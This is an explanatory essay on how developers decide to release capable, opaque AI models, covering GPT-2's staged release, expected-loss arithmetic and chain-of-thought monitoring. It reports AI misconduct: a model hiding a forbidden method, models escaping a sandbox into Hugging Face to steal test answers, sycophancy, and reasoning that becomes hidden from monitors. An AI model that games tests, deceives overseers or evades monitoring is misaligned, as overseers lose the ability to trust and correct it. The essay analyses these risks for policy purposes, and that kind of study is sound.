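# High capability and low transparency in AI models: the arguments and evidence on release decisions

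## What capability, transparency and release mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A company that has trained one has to decide who may use it: only its own staff, a few chosen partners, paying customers, or anybody who wants to download a copy. Many researchers and policymakers think this decision is riskiest when the model is highly capable and people know little about it. The terms of this judgement are hard to define, and "transparency" in particular has two different meanings.

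### Capability and how developers measure it

Capability means what a model can do when people prompt it well, give it tools and train it to perform at its best, even if it doesn't normally do those things. A chatbot that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. This matters for release because the people who get hold of a model may try harder to draw out its abilities than its makers did. OpenAI accepts in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, that a developer who plans to share a model widely should consider how a malicious party could modify it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

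The easiest way to measure capability is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which anyone can compare models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2, lists its score on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, as 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score 92% or more. Seven years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the problems of the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, where an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Such scores track progress well enough, but they are little help in judging harm, because proving a theorem in geometry is harmless.

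Dangerous-capability tests are designed around a possible harm. OpenAI says it starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how, and then tests for the abilities that would make this possible. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models could turn weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

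Trials with experts and other human participants take longer and cost more, but they can show whether a model's output helps its users or influences its readers. When OpenAI was deciding how to release GPT-2, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on four ideologies and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each. A Cornell University team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported both results in its November 2019 release notes.

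All of these methods are better at showing that a model can do a dangerous task than at showing that it can't. When a model fails, the testers may not have brought out its full ability.

Companies tie such results to decisions through a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before the developer uses or releases it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework or law requires stronger safeguards.

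### Two kinds of transparency

Developer transparency is how much a developer tells people outside the company about a model, its tests and its risks. Developers do this mainly through a system card (some call it a model card), which they usually publish at launch and which describes the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and known risks. Model transparency is how well people with full access to the model, including its developer, can understand why it acts as it does.

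A company can publish hundreds of pages about a model's behaviour and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages and includes some unflattering findings. In one episode, an earlier version of the model obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Outsiders learn a good deal from such a disclosure, but a description of what a model did does not explain what inside the model produced the behaviour. A company may also study a model closely for months and publish nothing. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a finished model's existence may be known only to a small group at its developer.

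The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts, distinguishes two problems. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers do not yet understand well enough how models function, and economic incentives discourage companies from being open. A disclosure law can address the second problem, but it cannot make companies publish what nobody knows. The common claim that the most capable models are among the least transparent is usually about disclosure.

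Transparency is also distinct from release, although people often use "open" for both. Solaiman sorts what a developer can share into the model itself, materials that help others analyse its risks (test results, information on the training data) and materials that help others rebuild it (training code, settings). A developer can share any of these and withhold the rest. Publishing a model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, lets anyone inspect them but does not explain why the model acts as it does. Anthropic did roughly the opposite with Mythos Preview, publishing a very long system card but giving only selected partners access to the model.

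### The range of release options

Release is any step that gives more people access to a model. Internal deployment comes before release and is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research. The options are usually laid out on a gradient that goes back to Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and who earlier worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI. Its six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The version below merges some of these levels and gives fine-tuning its own row because it changes what users can do to a model.

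| Step | Who gains access | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and software they run | Yes, unless someone leaks or steals the parameters |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers; not reliably, if partners hold a copy |
| Public service | Anyone with an account, through a chat window or a programming interface | Yes, by closing accounts or switching the model off |
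| Fine-tuning access | Customers who train their own variant on the developer's servers | Yes, since the variants sit on the same servers |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the parameters and run them | No |

"Reversible" here applies only to access. A company that withdraws a model cannot withdraw the text, code or advice the model has already given. Partners can also pass their access on to others, and Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether they share a screen, a password or the parameters themselves. In 2022, Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, starting with a hosted version, but the parameters leaked 12 days later.

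A developer that offers a model as a public service keeps some control over its use, even with many users. It can track users, watch for risky behaviour and limit how many requests each user makes. Fine-tuning access reduces that control because customers can also alter the model's behaviour, but the developer can still see who is doing so and stop them.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses control over their use, and anyone can run the model unobserved, retrain it or remove its content filters. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model far more thoroughly than any interface would allow, and users do not depend on one company's goodwill. Fully open release also includes the training data and code.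 EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released its GPT-J model this way.

Solaiman saw a tension in this range between limiting risk and concentrating power, because every restriction leaves more decisions with a few large companies. Her survey of systems from 2018 to 2022 found that developers, especially large companies, moved towards the closed end after GPT-2.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, argued that this picture leaves out access, which is whether people can actually use a component once it is available. It split access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (the skill a user needs) and utility (how well the system serves the user's purpose, including the languages it handles). Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at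 least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. A closed model with a good chat interface may reach many more people, including malicious ones with little technical skill. The steps in the table therefore rank how much control a developer gives up, but they are a poor guide to how many people will use the model.

### GPT-2, the first well-known case

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model because it did not know what the effects would be. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, though they were not always sensible and sometimes described fires burning under water. On 14 February OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, training data and training code. The company feared that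 people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Each version had open weights, so no release could be reversed, and the safeguard was to release weaker models first. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secured interface. Companies today more often give different audiences different models. Nolan (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released one model,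 Fable 5, to the general public and another, Mythos 5, to vetted partners.

What OpenAI learned along the way influenced its decision. In the Cornell survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to publish. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding deserves some caution, because Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums. They found people with little technical skill discussing misuse there, but conceded that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

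Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics in language processing as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach in comments to MIT Technology Review but doubted that it warranted the fanfare. A practical objection was that other people could build the same thing, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Holding a model back gains time only if others do the same, and the norm in AI research was to publish code promptly. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based partly on 42 interviews with members of the research community, found that this norm made the new restrictions precarious.

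In hindsight the fear about GPT-2 looks more premature than mistaken. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, reviewed the predictions in 2024 and concluded that every misuse they named had happened, but mostly later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. He thought the team had imagined culprits as skilled as itself, whereas abuse spread once simple interfaces appeared. He also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back its warnings, and suspected that withholding the model had provoked rivals into copying it. OpenAI could not have kept control for long in any case, because training became much less expensive. Clark roughly estimated that a training run that cost $50,000 in 2019 cost about $250 five years later, and Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) put the figure at around $20.

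People involved in the release of GPT-2 still disagree about its lesson. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of the model as "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, rejected this account. He said in posts quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that no such belief had played any part, and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. He objected most to the burden of proof he saw in OpenAI's account, under which a company keeps releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

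Brundage is right on this point. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that does not show that OpenAI could have known this in February 2019. Withholding a model's parameters is also reversible, unlike publishing them. Clark's criticism is harder to answer because it concerns the quality of the evidence behind the warning. The same dispute returned with Mythos Preview, which Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* describes as the first model since GPT-2 that a major developer had called too dangerous to release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a repeat of the 2019 routine. The Decoder replied, in effect, that this time Anthropic had real software flaws to show as evidence.

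### Capability and transparency combined

Combining high or low capability with high or low transparency gives four kinds of model. The table simplifies by assuming that both kinds of transparency rise and fall together. "High" capability is relative to other models at the time of judging, so GPT-2 has moved from the top row to the bottom one even though its parameters haven't changed.

| | High transparency | Low transparency |
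|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | The model could do serious harm, but developers and outsiders know where much of the danger lies and can fit safeguards to it. | The model could do serious harm, and whoever decides on its release has to guess how, how often and at whose hands. |
| **Low capability** | People understand the model well and it can do little damage, so its release gives little cause for dispute. | The model may surprise its users, but its weakness limits what a surprise can cost. |

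## Why the combination is judged worse than either part

The argument for special caution with a capable, opaque model (one low in either kind of transparency) has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. A more capable model can do more harm if it has a flaw or if someone misuses it.
2. When people know little about a model, they are less likely to find a problem and fix it before it does harm.
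3. These two effects multiply.
4. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it releases a model that is both capable and opaque.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told the US Commerce Department that the AI systems of the time were safe mainly because they were too weak to cause a catastrophe. It thought people understood the inner workings of AI far too poorly for the risks that stronger systems would bring. It wanted developers to publish a model's weights only if they could be confident that no significant harm would follow. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues much the same in *An Alien Mind*. He believes that no company has solved alignment (getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

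*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, so the article is better evidence of the mood inside these companies than of how dangerous the models are.

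### Capability and the size of the harm

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview helps test the first premise because it separates capability from bad behaviour. The company called the model its best-aligned to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this admission as one of the most important sentences in the system card. It repeats Anthropic's comparison to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because greater skill makes more dangerous climbs possible.

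Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the same model, states that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at software engineering and hacking, and therefore better at getting around restrictions. People also used it more autonomously. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely while a model is unreliable at complex work and people review what it produces, and more likely once a model handles large technical tasks with little oversight. Greater capability therefore increases the risk in two ways, because the model can do more and people let it do more. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* points out that the company benefits when people think the model is brilliant.

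In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, when they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test. This is harder to dismiss as marketing. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared it to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably not have escaped.

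The first premise needs qualifying because the same ability can also prevent harm. According to Mint, Mythos Preview found severe weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Anthropic gave software companies access to the model so they could fix the weaknesses in their own products. Greater capability raises the harm a model could do, but the balance of harm and benefit depends on who gets to use the model first.

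### Transparency and the chance of finding a flaw

The second premise applies differently to the two kinds of transparency. A developer that can see why its model acts as it does can find flaws itself, while publishing its tests lets outsiders find flaws in the tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example of how publishing tests might help. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had missed this, and the article suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake.

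Published documents might have helped people catch the flattery in OpenAI's update, but nobody can rerun the release to find out. Ordinary users noticed it within days without any documents, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Wide use is enough to detect a flaw that appears so often. Transparency matters more for flaws that appear rarely, that the model conceals, or that the first person to discover would rather exploit than report.

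Disclosure can also reduce risk without anyone finding a flaw, by making flaws less likely or less damaging. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies may improve their practices to look "best in class" next to competitors who publish theirs. A company that reports a dangerous capability early also gives others time to prepare, which is why Transformer argues that such findings should reach biosecurity experts and officials immediately.

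Experts disagree about whether opacity is a danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey conducted in repeated rounds) of 272 experts, one respondent thought that the lack of interpretability makes people extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks. Another did not consider missing transparency a meaningful risk in itself and preferred to count its effects under the harms that follow from it. These views are compatible if opacity does no damage alone but makes other dangers harder to stop.

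### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and only the way they combine matters. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d the chance that someone catches the flaw in time, and L the loss if nobody does. Then

expected loss = p × (1 − d) × L.

Suppose that every model has a 0.1 probability of having a flaw, and that people catch a flaw with probability 0.9 in a transparent model and 0.3 in an opaque one. Suppose also that an uncaught flaw causes 1 unit of harm if the model is weak and 100 units if it is strong.

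| | Transparent (d = 0.9) | Opaque (d = 0.3) | What transparency saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak model (L = 1)** | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.06 |
| **Strong model (L = 100)** | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 | 6 |

Compared with the weak, transparent model, extra capability alone adds 0.99 to the expected loss, and opacity alone adds 0.06. Together they add 6.99, which is 5.94 more than the sum of their separate effects. Opacity makes the expected loss seven times larger for both the weak and the strong model, but the third premise is about absolute losses, which are what people suffer.

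Anthropic uses a similar structure for Mythos Preview, although without numbers. It reasons that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so it assesses the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that monitoring and security fail to stop it. A better-behaved model can therefore be riskier, because a higher chance of success and greater possible damage can outweigh a lower chance of an attempt.

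Multiplying averages understates the expected loss if people tend to miss the worst flaws. Suppose half the flaws in the strong, opaque model would each cause a loss of 10 and the other half a loss of 190, so the average is still 100. If people catch half of the minor flaws but only a tenth of the serious ones, d still averages 0.3, but the expected loss is 8.8 instead of 7. A pattern like this is likely if a capable model can hide its own misbehaviour.

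### When a delay pays for itself

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three alone. Evidence takes time to gather, and a developer should wait for it only if it is worth more than the wait costs. If testing for t months raises the chance of catching a flaw from d₀ to d₁, and each month of delay costs c, then the delay pays for itself when

c × t < p × (d₁ − d₀) × L.

Suppose each month of delay loses 0.5 units. If tests would make the opaque model as transparent as the other one, they would save 6 units for the strong model, enough to justify a delay of up to twelve months. For the weak model they would save 0.06 units, which justifies less than four days. With the strong model, even tests that raise d only from 0.3 to 0.4 would still save 1 unit and justify a delay of up to two months.

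This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise release the model, but it could also choose never to release it. Suppose that releasing the strong model brings a benefit of 5. Releasing it without test evidence would then be worth 5 − 7 = −2, so the developer does better to withhold it, which is worth 0. Releasing it after successful testing is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the evidence is worth 4. If the benefit is less than 1, even the transparent version isn't worth releasing, and the tests have no value for this decision.

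A more serious weakness is that I've charged both models the same price for delay. *Practical* benefits usually grow with capability as well.

That favours the weak model in the comparison. If each month of delay means a loss of 0.5 for the strong model and only 0.005 for the weak one, both can be delayed twelve months. Holding strong models to a higher standard is therefore justified only if the possible harm grows faster with capability than the loss from waiting does. This is plausible for a model that can break into computers, but less so for one that mainly proves theorems.

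Authors who accept the fourth premise differ in how much evidence they want. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that, other things being equal, people should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves outcomes or saves effort. That exception is wide, because a developer almost always expects its model to improve something. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for danger thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty, and for response plans that include refusing a release.

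Pachocki makes the most specific proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and it applies to development as well as release. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further abilities that he can't name in advance at around 0.68 to 0.7.

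However, stronger evidence may not be available. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A developer pressed for more evidence could write a longer safety case and learn little about whether the system is safe.

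It can also reduce the possible loss by limiting access, and the same paper notes that different levels of risk may call for different release strategies. If a release to selected partners cuts L from 100 to 10, the expected loss of the strong, opaque model drops from 7 to 0.7, below that of the transparent model on full release. But this works only if the harm stays within the group that has access, and in July 2026 it spread beyond that group.

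### Where the formula breaks down

Finding a flaw does not help unless someone acts on it, so d is the chance of noticing a flaw multiplied by the chance of then fixing it. If a company notices 90% of its flaws and fixes a third of those, d is 0.3, the same as for the opaque model. For example, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the GPT-4o update. It launched the update anyway because other tests and a trial with users looked good. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would knowingly accept dangers for the sake of profit.

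Disclosure can also raise p, since attackers read the documents too. In the example, full transparency for the strong model remains worthwhile unless it makes a serious flaw or misuse seven times as likely, because 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 is again 7. If a disclosure raises d only from 0.3 to 0.4, an increase in p from 0.1 to about 0.117 cancels its benefit. It therefore makes sense to withhold details that help attackers much more than they help reviewers.

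The most troubling possibility is that capability itself lowers d, the chance of catching a flaw. Pachocki reports that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning. Stronger models are also more likely to recognise a test. If greater capability lowers d for the strong, "transparent" model from 0.9 to 0.6, its expected loss rises from 1 to 4, however much the developer publishes. In that case, a strong model that people understand may not be an option yet.

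Capability can also raise d, because good models can help monitor and study other models. Anthropic said that its monitoring and alignment assessment had both improved since Opus 4.6. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute significantly to this work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with what it could contribute to training new models. Developers have not compensated by becoming more transparent. The average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

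### Objections

Some critics would say that the focus on strong models overlooks the harm that weak, opaque systems have already done. In Australia's well-documented Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to average welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records and compare the result with what they had reported each fortnight. People with irregular work received demands for debts they did not owe, based on a calculation that few of them could reconstruct. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

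This objection is correct about the first premise as people usually state it. The loss depends on what a system can do, how many people it affects, and how much power its operator has over them. A loss of 1 for each of a hundred people is still 100, so regulators have no reason to ignore weak systems. But Robodebt could hurt only people a government had given it power over. The models that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, which only a capable system can do. Robodebt also supports the second premise, because the people who received the demands could not see the mistake and the officials who had been warned of it carried on.

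Society also relies on technologies that few people understand. Most passengers can't explain a jet engine, but engineers can, whereas Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that no description people can fully understand captures its overall behaviour. General anaesthetics are a better comparison, because doctors used them for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and the explanation is still incomplete. Regulators accept such drugs because trials show what happens to patients, and Newman and colleagues note that regulators do not leave the manufacturer as the only judge of safety. So people can accept a technology without understanding it if they have enough evidence about its outcomes, which is close to what the fourth premise requires.

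A long safe record is one form of such evidence. Mint observes that developers have built far more powerful models since GPT-2 without a catastrophe. That is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it seems. In the worked example, an opaque model has a 0.07 chance of an uncaught serious flaw, so ten such models would all turn out harmless about 48% of the time (0.93 to the power of 10). If MIRI is right that early systems were safe because they were weak, their record is also little evidence of whether anyone would have caught a dangerous flaw.

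For Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals over long use, and that a similar training process would probably produce a similar result. It sensibly gave this argument less weight than before. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases, and the safe record of earlier models is good evidence about a new model only to the extent that the new model resembles them.

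The objection that carries the most weight with me is the cost of delay.

 

Pachocki himself says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that opponents of a slowdown also argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. In the formula, c therefore includes the damage that other models do while a better defence is not being used. Waiting is also less valuable if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, since the harm then happens anyway.

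But defenders don't need a public release to benefit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software companies first, and Mint considered this head start sensible because rivals were bound to build models with similar hacking skills eventually. How long a delay remains useful depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems and how soon rivals build such models. Both are hard to estimate, and a developer that waits indefinitely for certainty will lose the advantage.

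### Known and unknown risks

A developer may know that a model is dangerous or be unsure how dangerous it is. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and its August 2026 risk report also discusses the change. Whether ignorance should count against a model in this way is an old question in decision theory.

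Daniel Ellsberg showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people treat known and unknown odds differently. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls makes both choices right, so these people are avoiding the unknown odds themselves. On the standard theory, this is a mistake. If d could be anything from 0 to 0.6 with an average of 0.3, the expected loss of the strong, opaque model is still 7.

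The standard theory nevertheless gives a good reason to treat known and unknown risks differently before release, because a developer can learn about an unknown risk. Take two strong, opaque models whose release would bring a benefit of 8. Model A has a known 0.1 chance of a serious flaw. Model B comes from a new training method, which is equally likely to have made that chance 0 or 0.2. Both have an expected loss of 7, so releasing either one immediately is worth 1. Now suppose a test can show whether Model B's chance of a serious flaw is 0 or 0.2.

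The test changes nothing for Model A. For Model B, half the time it shows that the risk is 0, and the release is worth 8. The other half of the time it shows a risk of 0.2, and the developer withholds the model because the expected loss of 14 exceeds the benefit of 8. The average value is 4 with the test and 1 without it, so the developer should accept a delay that loses less than 3 units. A developer that releases Model B first and learns the truth later can still withdraw it from its own servers, but can't withdraw weights it has already published.

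A stricter rule would have the developer assume the worst plausible value of d, which is 0. The expected loss is then 10 instead of 7. But someone can always imagine a worse case, and a developer that takes every such case seriously will never release anything. The margins of safety that Newman and colleagues propose are a moderate form of the same idea.

Regulators and the public also have a practical reason to treat an untested model as somewhat worse than average, because doing so gives the developer an incentive to run tests and show the results. If they treat it as average, a company that suspects the results would be bad does better not to test.

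## When the developer cannot see how its model reasons

Waiting for test results is worthwhile only if they are not misleading. A developer has full access to its own model and can gather evidence by observing how the model behaves in tests, reading its chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts), and studying its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text).

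Behaviour is the most direct evidence, because harm comes from what a model does. But a test covers only the situations that someone thought to set up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the flagship model released that September, illustrates this. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in nearby systems that it had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a different simulation, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

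The chain of thought can show a plan before the model carries it out, and the reason for an action afterwards. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what OpenAI's models had done when they broke into Hugging Face. But the chain of thought may leave out what matters. Activations can show what a model does not write down, though researchers can interpret only part of them.

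### Why written reasoning is informative

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. While a standard Transformer computes one token, information moves only up the stack. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, inferred that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text. Similarly, most people can multiply 6 by 14 in their heads but need paper for 6,837 by 1,492.

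The paper had 41 authors, including Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They noted that models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to, though training could end this.

A model's written reasoning is often more candid than its answer, because developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning before it. A model that has learned not to admit to cheating in its answers may still plan it in its reasoning. Researchers have found phrases as explicit as "Let's hack" in models' reasoning.

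A model may be unsafe even if its chain of thought looks clean, and Korbak and colleagues did not claim otherwise. The text may leave out the incriminating part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. The reader is usually another AI model, the monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the steps that lead to the answer. Any generally capable language model can grade both. High scores mean the text is readable and fairly complete, but not that it would expose misbehaviour.

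OpenAI tests this more directly. One model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. In some tasks OpenAI adds a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In others only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps. The monitor also predicts facts that OpenAI can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

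The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent cases. OpenAI runs each test with monitors that are given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or all of these.

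A separate test measures controllability, or how well a model can shape its own reasoning text on request. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it all in lowercase. Low scores are good because a model that cannot follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning probably cannot disguise that reasoning either.

### What can reduce monitorability

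If a developer rewards reasoning text for looking safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking text instead of reasoning safely. Korbak and colleagues warned that this can also happen indirectly. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. A penalty for length may teach the model to skip important steps. Even training that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning text drift from ordinary English, since nothing rewards readability.

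Korbak and colleagues took no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems, but embarrassing passages would put pressure on the company to train such passages away. They also thought that some forms of training on the reasoning text might make models substantially safer, so an absolute ban on such training could prevent those gains.

A model can also do more of its thinking without text. In a looped Transformer (also called recurrent depth), tokens pass several times through the same block of layers before the model writes anything. Each pass is a step of reasoning that leaves nothing to read. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them.

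Astra uses this design for part of its network. After the first press report, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

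### What OpenAI found in Astra

Korbak and colleagues had advised developers to publish monitorability results in system cards and to weigh them in deployment decisions. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI released Astra despite a decrease in monitorability, but it published the results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, includes the decrease in its list of the seven most important facts about the launch's safety.

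| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same kind of test, run by AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test (OpenAI) | 2.8% | 9.6% |
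| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, followed only 1.7% of the instructions in the first row.

Under ordinary conditions, OpenAI's monitor got less information from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote more. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI traced part of this gain to quirks of the tests. A monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

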